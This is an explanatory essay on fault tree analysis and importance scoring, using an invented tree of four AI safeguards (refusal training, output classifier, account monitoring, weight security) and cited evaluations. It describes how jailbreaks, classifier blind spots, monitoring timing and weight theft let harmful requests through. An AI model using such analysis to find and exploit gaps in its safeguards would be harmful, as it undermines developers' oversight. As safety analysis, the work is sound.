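# How the structure and detail of a fault tree change which AI safeguards look most important

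## Fault trees, importance scores and an example with four AI safeguards

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. One unwanted outcome, the top event, sits at the top, and the smaller failures that could cause it branch out below. The branches end in basic events, which are failures that the analyst assigns a probability directly and does not break down further. The analyst uses these probabilities and the logic of the branches to calculate the probability of the top event and importance scores, which rank the basic events by how much each one matters to the top event. Engineers use those rankings to decide which safeguard to test, repair or pay for first.

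An importance score depends on the shape of the fault tree as well as the probabilities. Before entering any numbers, the analyst chooses that shape by deciding how finely to divide each safeguard, how to join the failures and which routes to harm to draw. Any of these decisions can reorder the ranking.

Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, dates fault tree analysis to 1961, when engineers used it to look for faults in a missile launch control system. According to Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a calculation during the Apollo project gave such a low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back that it discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) earlier, after the Three Mile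 Island accident of 1979. PRA estimates the probability of a harm by breaking it into combinations of simpler events, and fault trees are one of its main tools.

### Gates and minimal cut sets

Gates join the events in a tree. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. Suppose that two failures A and B are independent, so that knowing about one tells nothing about the other. Then:

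P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The subtraction in the second line is needed because the plain sum double-counts the cases in which both failures happen. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, the AND gate gives 0.005 and the OR gate gives 0.145, which is 29 times as high.

The first formula holds only if A and B are independent. The general rule for an AND gate multiplies P(A) by the probability of B given that A has happened, and Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the result can be much larger than the simple product of P(A) and P(B). In the extreme case, the failure with probability 0.1 happens every time the failure with probability 0.05 does. The two then occur together with probability 0.05, which is ten times the simple product of 0.005.

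A cut set is a group of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a group that is no longer enough. An analyst can find the minimal cut sets of a small tree by eye, but for larger trees Jahanian describes a mechanical procedure that starts with a table containing only the top event. The analyst works down the tree, replacing each gate with its inputs. Inputs to an AND gate go side by side in the same row, and inputs to an OR gate each get their own row. Once the table contains only basic events, the analyst deletes any row that contains every event in another row. The remaining rows are the minimal cut sets.

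Jahanian's example is an industrial safety system with three sensors, a logic solver, a relay and two valves. It fails if both of its paths for detecting a hazard fail, or if both valves fail to act. The procedure produces seven minimal cut sets, each a pair of components. One of these, the pair of valves, accounts for about 95 percent of the probability of the top event with Jahanian's failure data.

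If the events in a minimal cut set are independent, the probability of the cut set is the product of their probabilities. The probability of the top event is the probability that at least one minimal cut set occurs. Much software estimates this by adding the cut sets' probabilities, which is called the rare-event approximation. The estimate is never too low, and it is accurate when the probabilities are small.

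### The example tree

The example has four AI safeguards, and all of its probabilities are invented. The top event is that a harmful request succeeds on a hosted model, which is one that a company runs on its own servers and users reach from outside.

```
Harmful request succeeds (OR)
├── All three serving safeguards fail (AND)
│   ├── R: refusal training fails       0.1
│   ├── C: output classifier fails      0.05
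│   └── M: account monitoring fails     0.2
└── W: weight security fails            0.0005
```

Real systems have all four safeguards. Refusal training (R) teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against disallowed biological, chemical and cybersecurity content, including practice against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The implied failure rate of 0.085 is close to the example's 0.1 but doesn't support that number, because tests with deliberately hard prompts don't measure how often refusals fail in general.

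The output classifier (C) is separate software that checks what the model produces. OpenAI runs a real-time monitor that checks relevant prompts as well as responses. It sends riskier cyber content for deeper review and blocks content that falls outside policy. OpenAI also uses classifiers that track patterns in the model's internal activations and can withhold text from the user while a second check runs.

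Account monitoring (M) acts on users rather than single responses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated detection, human review and investigations among the company's tools after launch. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes similar work, in which the company investigates patterns of violations and may act against the account. A ban that comes after the harm cannot prevent it, so monitoring fails (event M) if the attacker gets what they came for before anyone closes the account. Monitoring has a real chance to succeed only if the attack takes time. OpenAI assumes this for biological weapons, where it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. The "request" in the example therefore stands for one attacker's whole effort, and all four probabilities refer to that effort.

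Weight security (W) protects the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. OpenAI protects its unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logging and access controls that include approval by several people. In the tree, a failure of W is enough on its own to cause the top event, because someone who has stolen the weights can run the model on other hardware, where there is no classifier and no account to close, and can retrain it until it stops refusing.

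An AND gate over R, C and M is the natural first drawing because developers describe their own designs as defence in depth. This means using several layers of safeguards so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers were adopting this strategy to limit the effect of individual failures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies the phrase to the whole life of a model, from research to public release.

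SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested several configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant with the system-level classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, while the variants with full production safeguards refused every time. An AND gate represents this behaviour, in which one layer fails but the system holds. The result is weaker evidence for multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, because one layer can stop what another misses on one test and still share a weakness with it elsewhere. OpenAI trains its biological refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards, which would be unnecessary if they were independent by default. The example still assumes independence, to keep the arithmetic exact.

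The example is also optimistic about how well safeguards work. In the tests that the *International AI Safety Report* covers, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. The analysis below does not depend on the invented numbers being realistic.

The table procedure first splits the top event, an OR gate, into two rows, one for the AND gate and one for W. It then replaces the AND gate in the first row with its inputs, R, C and M. The minimal cut sets are therefore {R, C, M} and {W}. {R, W} would also cause the top event, but it is not minimal because W alone is enough.

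The first cut set has probability 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001. The second has probability 0.0005. The top event has probability 0.001 + 0.0005 − 0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0014995, or 0.0015 after rounding.

### Three ways to score importance

In *Importance of Basic Events*, Haugen and Rausand start from the intuition that an event's importance should depend on its position in the tree and its probability. The standard measures weigh these two factors differently.

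Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) asks how much of the present risk runs through a given event:

FV = P(at least one minimal cut set containing the event occurs) ÷ P(top event)

For R this is 0.001 ÷ 0.0014995, or 0.667. C and M get the same score because they belong to the same cut set. W gets 0.0005 ÷ 0.0014995, or 0.333. The four scores add up to about 2.3 rather than 1, because the probability of {R, C, M} counts in full towards each of its three members.

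Birnbaum importance, which the statistician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969, asks how much difference it makes whether the event happens:

Birnbaum = P(top event if the event is certain) − P(top event if the event is impossible)

The Birnbaum score is also the slope of the top-event probability, so a small increase in an event's probability raises the top-event probability by that increase times the score. With C set to 1, the first cut set needs only R and M, which has probability 0.02, and including W brings the top-event probability to 0.0205. With C set to 0, the first cut set cannot occur, which leaves only W's 0.0005. C's Birnbaum score is the difference, 0.020.

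Risk achievement worth (RAW) asks how many times worse things would get if the safeguard were certain to fail:

RAW = P(top event if the event is certain) ÷ P(top event)

For C, RAW is 0.0205 ÷ 0.0015, or 13.7. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend RAW for deciding which failures to prevent and which to make contingency plans for. They also allow RAW to be calculated as a difference instead of a ratio, so anyone comparing scores from two published analyses should check which version each used.

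Two other measures are common in the same literature. Risk reduction worth is the current top-event probability divided by what it would be if a given event were impossible, so it is the factor by which a perfect fix for that event would reduce the top-event probability. Criticality importance is the event's Birnbaum score times its own probability, divided by the top-event probability. It is the chance that the event caused the top event, given that the top event occurred.

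Here are the baseline scores for the example tree, with the invented inputs in the second column.

| Failure | Probability | FV | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: refusal training | 0.1 | 0.667 | 7.0 | 0.010 |
| C: output classifier | 0.05 | 0.667 | 13.7 | 0.020 |
| M: account monitoring | 0.2 | 0.667 | 3.7 | 0.005 |
| W: weight security | 0.0005 | 0.333 | 667 | 0.999 |

### Why the scores already disagree

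FV ranks weight security last, but RAW and Birnbaum rank it first by a huge margin. All three use the same tree and inputs, so the rankings differ only because the measures define importance differently.

W fails very rarely, so it accounts for only a third of the present risk, which is the share FV measures. But W has no backup, so the harm follows if it fails, and its Birnbaum score is therefore almost 1. Its RAW of 667 is 1 divided by the top-event probability. That is the highest RAW any event in this tree could have, and every event that forms a minimal cut set by itself would get the same value, however rare it was.

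FV gives R, C and M equal scores whatever their failure probabilities. If the output classifier (C) failed half the time instead of one time in twenty, all three FV scores would rise together and stay equal. RAW and Birnbaum do separate them, and both rank C first even though it is the most reliable of the three. The Birnbaum score for a member of this cut set is very nearly the product of the other members' failure probabilities, so C scores 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and M scores 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Losing C would raise the risk most because the two remaining safeguards are the ones that fail more often.

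Haugen and Rausand note that an event's Birnbaum score doesn't depend on the event's own probability, which they say may be seen as a weakness. It can also be an advantage when deciding which estimates to refine. They suggest starting with rough estimates, computing Birnbaum scores and then spending most of the research time on the events that score highest. In the example, most of that time would go to weight security. An error of 0.001 in the estimate for W would move the top event's probability from 0.0015 to 0.0025, while the same error for M would move it by 0.000005.

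For spending money on the safeguards themselves, the right measure depends on what the money buys. If a budget can halve any one of the four failure probabilities, halving R, C or M lowers the top event's probability to about 0.0010, while halving W lowers it only to about 0.00125. The three serving safeguards therefore tie for first place and weight security comes last, as in the FV ranking. If the budget instead cuts any one probability by 0.0004, spending it on W lowers the top event's probability to 0.0011, while spending it on R changes almost nothing, because R falls only from 0.1 to 0.0996. This gives Birnbaum's ranking. Neither assumption is obviously right for AI safeguards, because it is unclear whether going from 0.0005 to 0.0001 costs far more than going from 0.1 to 0.05. The differential importance measure includes the assumed pattern of change in its definition.

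### What the analyst chose before entering any numbers

Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20 percent of the basic events contributed more than 90 percent of the top-event probability, and the importance scores fell into clusters that were orders of magnitude apart. With gaps that wide, imprecise data rarely changes the ranking. But this argument only covers the numbers in a tree whose structure is already settled.

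Some changes to a fault tree's shape don't affect the importance scores. For example, "A and (B or C)" describes the same failures as "(A and B) or (A and C)". The two trees have the same minimal cut sets, so each event has the same scores in both. A problem can therefore have many correct fault trees.

Other changes alter the cut sets themselves. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published for its own analysts, uses a desk telephone to show how early these choices come. An analyst could stop at the instrument, or could include the line to the wall, the junction box on the pole or the switching equipment of the whole country. This choice sets the external boundary, which determines how comprehensive the analysis is. The analyst could also treat the telephone as one part or go down to its individual screws, which sets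 the limit of resolution and so the level of detail. The handbook ties both choices to the purpose of the analysis, the available money, time and staff, and whether failure data exist at a given level of detail. Two competent analysts with different budgets could easily draw different trees of the same system.

Even with R fixed at 0.1, C at 0.05, M at 0.2 and W at 0.0005, an analyst can change the ranking in three ways. The first is to change the limit of resolution, for example by splitting "the output classifier fails" into several events. The second is to change the external boundary by adding or leaving out pathways, meaning routes to the top event. The example has two pathways and leaves out, for instance, a careless employee who switches a safeguard off. The third is to move the AND and OR gates, whose placement depends on whether the safeguards really back one another up.

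## Splitting one safeguard into several events

The level of detail is the easiest of these choices to change, because an analyst can redraw one basic event without changing the rest of the tree. In the example tree, the output classifier (C) fails with probability 0.05. An analyst who knows more about classifiers than about the other safeguards may want to split C into several sub-events under a gate. This adds information about how the classifier fails but doesn't necessarily change how often it fails.

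Every version of the classifier event (C) below has the same total failure probability, 0.05, so that only the way the tree is drawn differs. The top-event probability therefore stays at 0.0014995, and refusal training (R), account monitoring (M) and weight security (W) keep their scores. Only the classifier's scores change, and which of them change depends on the gate. The sub-events are independent, and their probabilities are invented, like the rest of the example. Real analysts rarely keep the total fixed, because people tend to give a different total once they see an event split into pieces.

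### Five ways to fail under an OR gate

Suppose that the classifier can miss harmful output in five ways. The output may be in a language that the classifier handles badly, or in code. The attacker may spread it over many harmless-looking answers. The subject may be missing from the classifier's training data, or an outage may leave one product unfiltered. Any of these is enough, so the five sub-events go under an OR gate. If there are n equally likely sub-events, each needs a probability of

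q = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/n)

For n = 5 this is 0.0102, which is slightly more than a fifth of 0.05 because two of the failures can happen during the same attack and still count as one classifier failure.

The minimal cut set {R, C, M} now becomes five cut sets, from {R, C1, M} to {R, C5, M}. Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) for C1 counts only the one that contains C1:

FV of each part = 0.1 × 0.0102 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0014995 = 0.136

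As a single event, the classifier had an FV of 0.667 and ranked above weight security, which has 0.333. Each of the five parts now ranks well below weight security. Splitting the classifier into three parts is enough to put each part below weight security, with an FV of 0.226. With two parts, each has an FV of 0.338, barely above weight security.

Each of the five failures has the same risk achievement worth (RAW) as the unsplit event, 13.7. If any one of them is certain, the classifier is certain to fail, which is the condition used to calculate RAW for the unsplit event.

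Birnbaum importance falls a little. Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, set out a rule of Birnbaum's for modules. A module is a group of components that affects the rest of the system only through whether the group as a whole works. The rule is:

Birnbaum score of a part for the system = its score for the module × the module's score for the system

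Each of the classifier's five sub-events affects whether the classifier fails only if the other four don't happen, which has a probability of (1 − 0.0102)^4, or 0.960. Multiplying this by the classifier's Birnbaum score of 0.0200 gives each sub-event a score of 0.0192.

A lower FV can have practical consequences because nuclear operators compare these scores with fixed thresholds. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives an example. In some applications, a component counts as high-importance if its FV is above 0.005 and its RAW is above 2, if its FV alone is above 0.1, or if its RAW alone is above 100. Other applications use other numbers, and some operators give more weight to one measure than to another. The committee thought any choice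 of criteria was likely to be somewhat arbitrary, and wrote that nobody knew how these choices related to the frequency of reactor damage.

The unsplit classifier's FV is well above the 0.1 threshold. If the analyst splits it into seven parts, each part has an FV of 0.097 and falls below the threshold. The parts would still reach the high category through the combined criterion, since 0.097 is above 0.005 and their RAW is still 13.7. But an operator who used only the 0.1 threshold would drop the classifier from the list because someone had described it in more detail. To bring each part's FV below 0.005, the analyst would need to split the classifier into 137 parts.

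The lower FV of each part is correct for some decisions. A fix that removed only the failures involving coded text would reduce the top-event probability by 13 percent, which is about equal to that part's FV. But comparing a part's FV with the FV of a whole safeguard, such as refusal training, is a mistake. If the analyst had split all four safeguards into five equal parts under OR gates, the parts of R, C and M would still rank above the parts of W. The ranking changes because the detail is uneven. Analysts tend to give the most detail to whatever they understand best, so FV can make the best-understood safeguard look the least important.

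### Two classifiers under an AND gate

Another analyst might open up the same safeguard and find two programs. One reads the text that the model produces, and the other reads the model's internal activations. Harmful output reaches the attacker only if both miss it, so these two failures go under an AND gate. An attack chain, in which the attacker has to complete several steps, has the same form. With n equally likely sub-events, each needs a probability of

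q = 0.05^(1/n)

With two classifiers, each has a failure probability of 0.2236. The cut set {R, C, M} becomes {R, C1, C2, M}, and its probability stays at 0.001. Both classifiers are in this cut set, so each has the same FV as the original event, 0.667.

RAW and Birnbaum importance fall sharply. If the first classifier is certain to fail, the second must still fail before harm can follow. The probability of the cut set rises to 0.1 × 0.2236 × 0.2, or 0.0045, and the top-event probability rises to 0.0050. This is 3.3 times the current value, whereas losing the unsplit classifier made the top event 13.7 times as likely. Birnbaum's module rule also explains the fall in Birnbaum importance. One classifier makes a difference only if the other fails, so the unsplit classifier's Birnbaum importance of 0.0200 is multiplied by 0.2236, giving 0.0045.

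| Event | Probability | FV | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C as one event | 0.05 | 0.667 | 13.7 | 0.0200 |
| Each of five parts, OR gate | 0.0102 | 0.136 | 13.7 | 0.0192 |
| Each of two parts, AND gate | 0.2236 | 0.667 | 3.3 | 0.0045 |
| R: refusal training | 0.1 | 0.667 | 7.0 | 0.0100 |
| M: account monitoring | 0.2 | 0.667 | 3.7 | 0.0050 |
| W: weight security | 0.0005 | 0.333 | 667 | 0.999 |

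Before the AND split, the classifier ranked first among R, C and M on both RAW and Birnbaum importance. After the split, its two halves tie for last, because within one cut set the event most likely to fail scores lowest on both measures. C had the lowest failure probability of the three, at 0.05, but each half has a failure probability of 0.2236, slightly above account monitoring's 0.2.

Adding more layers lowers each layer's score further. With three classifiers, each has a RAW of 2.1. With four, each has 1.7, which is below the threshold of 2 that some nuclear operators use. An analyst who scores the layers separately could conclude that none of them matters much, although losing all of them would still make the harm almost 14 times as likely.

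The same effect occurs with backup pumps and valves in nuclear plants. In *Risk-Informed Licensing Requirements for Manufacturing and Procurement of Components*, Siklossy, Bareith and colleagues (2024) sorted the equipment of Paks II, a planned nuclear plant in Hungary, by its importance to risk. They warn that scoring redundant components only one at a time would obscure their role, since each may score low because the others are there. They therefore calculated combined scores for redundant equipment that was due to get the same treatment, and accounted for failures that disable several of the components at once.

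### Rules for scoring groups of events

Fault tree software normally gives one importance score per basic event. Dutuit and Rauzy (2015), in *On the extension of Importance Measures to complex components*, note that importance measures are defined primarily for trees whose basic events describe component failures. When a safeguard has several basic events, the analyst needs a way to derive the safeguard's score from the scores of those events.

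In *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) state that the importance of a group of components has no simple relationship to the importance of each component. They conclude that some common measures don't realistically show how sensitive the total risk is to changes in the inputs. They recommend starting from the decision the analyst is trying to inform, and grouping all the basic events that represent the affected ways of failing. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards cited their paper and made the related point that a group can matter to risk even if none of its members does individually.

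NEI, the trade association of the US nuclear industry, offers operators a shortcut in its draft guideline NEI 00-04. The operator adds up the FV scores of a component's failure modes and takes the largest of their RAW scores. The guideline's example is a valve with six basic events, including failure to open, failure to stay closed and several events in which more than one valve fails from the same cause. The largest of the six FV scores is 0.004, which is below the guideline's threshold of 0.005, but the six add up to 0.01082, which makes the valve a candidate for the safety-significant category.

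The same valve also shows why the operator has to consider redundancy separately. The largest RAW among its individual failures is only 1.7, because other valves can do the same job, but the event in which all three valves fail to open has a RAW of 54. NEI applies a separate threshold of 20 to such events because they disable two or more redundant trains of equipment together.

The shortcut works reasonably well on the OR split of the classifier. The five FV scores add up to 0.681, close to the original 0.667, and the largest RAW is the correct 13.7. It fails on the AND split, where the two FV scores add up to 1.33, which is impossible for a share of the total risk, and the largest RAW is 3.3 instead of 13.7. The guideline isn't at fault, because its sum is meant for failure modes of one component, any one of which is usually enough to disable it. But an analyst has to check the gate before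 using the shortcut.

Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, gives rules for scoring a group of events, which depend on the gate that joins them. Under an OR gate, the group's FV is the sum of its members' FV scores, and the group's RAW equals the RAW of any member. Under an AND gate, the group's FV equals the FV of any member, but there is no matching rule for RAW. In the example, each of the two classifiers has a RAW of 3.3, and losing both gives a RAW of 13.7, which is neither the sum of their scores (6.6) nor the product (about 11). The analyst has to set the probability of both events to 1 and recalculate the tree.

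The rule for sums under an OR gate is approximate. It gives 0.681 instead of 0.667 because it counts an attack twice if two of the classifier's weaknesses occur together. The difference is small here because the sub-events are rare, but it would grow if they were common.

The rare-event approximation causes more trouble with RAW, which much software calculates by replacing an event's probability with 1. Borgonovo gives the example of a component with three failure modes, any of which causes the top event. Setting the probabilities of two modes to 1 and adding all three gives the top event a probability greater than 2. In the OR split of the classifier, setting the probabilities of all five parts to 1 and adding would give a RAW of about 66, nearly five times the correct value.

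### The differential importance measure

Borgonovo and the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis had already proposed a way around the problem of groups. Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, introduced the differential importance measure (DIM), which is additive, so the score of a group is the sum of its members' scores. The analyst first assumes a small change in the probability of every basic event. An event's DIM is the share of the resulting change in risk that comes from that event:

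DIM = (Birnbaum score × assumed change in the event's probability) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all events)

The DIMs of all events in a tree therefore add up to 1. Borgonovo works out two patterns of change. If every probability changes by the same small amount, DIM ranks events in the same order as Birnbaum importance. If every probability changes by the same percentage, DIM ranks them in the order of their criticality importance, which also accounts for each event's own probability. In a demonstration with 20 basic events and made-up probabilities, one event ranked fifteenth when all probabilities changed by the same percentage and first when they changed by the same amount.

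An analyst can split a safeguard into parts and add up their DIMs, but the sum may differ from the safeguard's DIM before the split. In the example tree, C has a criticality importance of 0.667 as a single event, and the criticality scores of all four safeguards add up to 2.33. For changes of equal percentage, C's DIM is therefore 0.286, the same as R's and M's. After the AND split, each of the two classifiers has a criticality importance of 0.667, so the safeguard's total doubles to 1.33 and the sum over all events rises to 3.00. The classifier safeguard's DIM rises to 0.444, while those of R and M fall to 0.222. It now ranks first instead of tying with R and M, although it fails exactly as often as before.

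If the failure probability of each of two classifiers falls by 1 percent, the probability that both fail falls by about 2 percent. Splitting C therefore means comparing a 2 percent improvement in C with a 1 percent improvement in each of R and M. With n classifiers, their total would be n times as high as the value for the unsplit C, before dividing by the sum over all events.

Changing every event's probability by the same amount distorts the scores in the opposite direction. In the OR split, adding 0.0001 to the probability of each of the five sub-events adds almost 0.0005 to the classifier's total failure probability, so its DIM rises from 0.019 to 0.086. The AND split lowers the DIM from 0.019 to 0.009, which moves the classifier from about twice refusal training's score to just below it.

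The example is consistent with Borgonovo's proof that a component's DIM equals the sum of the DIMs of its basic events. The proof calculates the change in the component from the changes in its basic events, so it holds for any change they produce. To get the same DIM before and after an AND split, an analyst has to reduce each classifier's failure probability by half a percent, so that the safeguard as a whole still improves by 1 percent. This brings the DIM back to 0.286, but the analyst has to decide beforehand which events make up one safeguard.

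The doubled score can also be correct. If one new set of training examples would improve both classifiers by 1 percent, and the same money would improve refusal training by only 1 percent, the money does about twice as much good when spent on the classifiers. DIM is useful when the assumed changes describe real options. If an analyst applies the same percentage to every box only because it is the software's default, the scores partly reflect how many boxes each safeguard was split into.

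### Scores for a whole safeguard

Instead of combining the scores of the parts, the analyst can go back to the definitions of FV and RAW and apply them to all the parts of a safeguard at once:

Whole-safeguard FV = P(at least one minimal cut set containing any part occurs) ÷ P(top event)

Whole-safeguard RAW = P(top event if every part is certain) ÷ P(top event)

In the OR split, a cut set containing part of the classifier occurs if R and M both fail and at least one of the five sub-events happens, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.001. In the AND split, the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2236 × 0.2236, also 0.001, so the whole-safeguard FV is 0.667 in both. The whole-safeguard RAW is also the same in both splits, at 13.7, because the classifier is certain to fail under either gate if all its parts are certain to fail.

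This works for any number of parts and any mixture of gates inside the classifier, as long as the classifier's total failure probability stays the same and its parts appear nowhere else in the tree. A part that also helps to defeat refusal training would break the second condition.

| Score for the classifier | One event | Five parts, OR | Two parts, AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the parts' FV | 0.667 | 0.681 | 1.33 |
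| Largest RAW of a part | 13.7 | 13.7 | 3.3 |
| DIM, equal percentages | 0.286 | 0.282 | 0.444 |
| DIM, equal amounts | 0.019 | 0.086 | 0.009 |
| Whole-safeguard FV | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Whole-safeguard RAW | 13.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

Sources disagree on whether Birnbaum importance can be extended to groups of events. The Birnbaum score is a partial derivative, and Haskin, Huang and colleagues (1994) extended a partial-derivative measure to groups in *Mean Importance Measures for Groups of Events in Fault Trees*. Borgonovo argues that no meaningful extension exists, because a partial derivative describes what happens when one input changes and the others stay fixed. This objection applies to the Birnbaum score as a slope. But the score is also the difference between the top-event probability when the event is certain and when it is impossible, which is easy to calculate for a group. An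 appendix to Borgonovo's paper calculates this difference for a pair of events, with reservations. For the classifier, this difference is 0.0200 in all three versions of the tree.

The whole-safeguard RAW of 13.7 also assumes that nothing else changes when the classifier fails. Borgonovo quotes the risk analyst C. L. Smith's advice to consider whether someone could repair a broken component in time, and whether its failure changes the probabilities of other events. During a classifier outage, an AI developer's staff might restrict the model until the classifier is working again, which would make the real increase in risk smaller than 13.7 times. The increase would be larger if the attack that beat the classifier also worked well against refusal training.

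The analyst can't tell from these scores what counts as one safeguard. The example treats the classifier and refusal training as separate, with RAWs of 13.7 and 7.0. A developer with one team in charge of both might reasonably treat them as a single safeguard against harmful answers. If both are certain to fail, only account monitoring is left, and the pair's RAW is 134. If the developer also includes account monitoring and calls all three "platform safeguards", their joint RAW is 667. This equals the RAW of weight security, because the failure of either one is now enough to cause the harm. All of these figures come from the same tree, so the analyst should group safeguards to match the decision being made, as Cheok et al. suggest. If the question is whether to switch off both classifiers during an upgrade, the analyst should score them together. If one of them will keep running, the analyst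 should use the RAW of 3.3.

### The Barlow-Proschan measure

One older measure can be summed across the parts of a safeguard without assuming any pattern of change. Barlow and Proschan (1975) introduced it in *Importance of system components and fault tree events* as an alternative to Birnbaum importance. Marichal and Mathonet (2011), in *On the extensions of Barlow-Proschan importance index and system signature*, describe the score as the probability that a given component's failure causes the system to fail, meaning that it is the last failure needed.

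Szajowski and Średnicka reproduce the proof that a module's score is the sum of its components' scores. A component can bring the system down only by bringing its module down, and if the components fail at different times, exactly one of them fails at the moment the module does. The components' chances of bringing the system down therefore add up to the module's chance of doing so. Birnbaum importance lacks this property because its module rule multiplies scores instead of adding them.

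The measure depends on the order of failures, so the analyst needs to know how long each component is likely to last as well as the probability that it fails. The example tree doesn't include how long components last. Suppose the four invented probabilities are chances of failing within one year, each safeguard has a constant failure rate, and nobody repairs anything. The classifier then scores 0.61, refusal training 0.28, account monitoring 0.09 and weight security 0.01.

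Weight security scores so low because the measure has no time limit. On average, the three serving safeguards have all failed after about 23 years, while weight security lasts about 2,000 years. Weight security accounts for a third of the risk under FV, which uses only the one-year probabilities.

If the analyst splits the classifier into five parts under an OR gate, each with a fifth of the failure rate, each part scores 0.12 and the total is still 0.61. An AND split can change the total even if it preserves the one-year failure probability. Two classifiers that each have a constant failure rate and a one-year failure probability of 0.2236 will both fail within the year with probability 0.05, the same as for the single classifier. But the pair lasts about 6 years on average, whereas the single classifier lasted between 19 and 20. The pair's total score is about 0.31, so refusal training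 moves into first place with about 0.50. The pair's total is correct for the new tree, but to keep the original 0.61, the analyst would have to match the single classifier's probability of having failed by every date, not just by the end of the first year.

This makes the Barlow-Proschan measure a poor fit for the example, whose probabilities refer to one attacker's whole effort. The measure suits machinery that wears out over a known period. To apply it to safeguards, a developer would need data on how long each one tends to last before someone gets past it. The developer would also have to drop the assumption that nobody repairs anything, since developers update their safeguards after attacks.

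### How far down to develop a tree

Textbooks on fault trees generally recommend choosing a tree's depth based on the available data. *Fault tree analysis*, a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, considers whether an analyst should stop at "valve failure" or go on to the valve's housing, stem and actuator. It advises making the tree about as detailed as the available information. The 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook* also includes this among its considerations.

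A developer that has tested its classifier only as a whole should leave it as one event in the fault tree, because dividing a measured failure rate of 0.05 into five guessed shares adds no information. A developer with separate test results for coded text, rare languages and long conversations has a good reason to split the event, because those results can show which weakness to fix first.

But splitting a safeguard according to the available data doesn't make importance scores comparable. If two developers had identical classifiers but different test programmes, the one that had tested more thoroughly would split its classifier into more parts, and each part would get a lower FV score. The data may also be available at a different level of detail from the one people use to make decisions. Siklossy and colleagues found this mismatch at Paks II. Risk analysts ideally divide a system into components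 for which they have the most realistic and least uncertain failure data, while the people who buy and maintain the equipment divide it by manufacturer and by what they can conveniently service together. Where the risk model was less detailed than the design, every smaller part received the score of the whole piece of equipment, because the model didn't distinguish between the parts.

An analyst of AI safeguards can make the fault tree as detailed as the test results support, and still compare the developer's options using a score for each whole safeguard. The analyst can then use the scores of the individual parts to decide what to repair inside the classifier.

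## Where the AND and OR gates are placed

In the example tree, a harmful request gets through only if refusal training, the classifier and account monitoring all fail, because a single AND gate joins them. Splitting the classifier into finer parts does not change this. Moving a safeguard out of the gate, or adding a cause that defeats two safeguards at once, changes the minimal cut sets and can therefore change the importance score of every safeguard in the tree, even those that were not moved.

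### Different drawings of the same logic

Many changes to the gates have no effect. Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, a tutorial from the University of Nottingham, draw one system of four components in two ways:

First tree: (A and B and C) or (B and D)

Second tree: B and (A or B or C) and (D or (A and C))

The second tree has more gates and repeats more events, but it has the same logic as the first. Once B has failed, "A or B or C" is true, so that bracket adds nothing. This leaves "B and (D or (A and C))", which multiplies out to the minimal cut sets {B, D} and {A, B, C}. The first tree has the same two minimal cut sets.

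If every component fails with probability 0.1, both trees give the top event a probability of 0.0109. In each tree, Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is 1 for B, 0.917 for D, and 0.092 for both A and C.

The drawing does matter if someone skips the reduction to cut sets. Working up the second tree gate by gate, and treating the three inputs to the top gate as independent, gives 0.1 × 0.271 × 0.109, or about 0.003. That is little more than a quarter of the correct value, because B appears in two of those inputs and the calculation treats it as two separate components. To check whether two trees are logically different, a reviewer should compare their minimal cut sets rather than their drawings.

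### Monitoring inside or outside the AND gate

Account monitoring (M) is under the AND gate only because the top event covers an attacker's whole effort. If the attacker needs only one harmful answer, any ban comes too late, so M no longer belongs under the AND gate, and the minimal cut sets become {R, C} and {W}.

With the other probabilities unchanged, the top-event probability rises from 0.0015 to 0.0055. The FV of refusal training (R) and the classifier (C) rises from 0.667 to 0.910, although neither safeguard has changed. Monitoring (M) is in no cut set, so its FV falls to 0 and its risk achievement worth (RAW) falls to 1, meaning that losing it would not change the top-event probability. The top event is now 3.7 times as likely, which matches M's RAW in the original tree because removing M from the gate is the same calculation as assuming that monitoring always fails.

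Keeping R at 0.1 and C at 0.05 isolates the effect of the gate. In practice, an analyst who redefined the top event would have to re-estimate both values, because an attacker gets fewer chances with one answer than in a long campaign.

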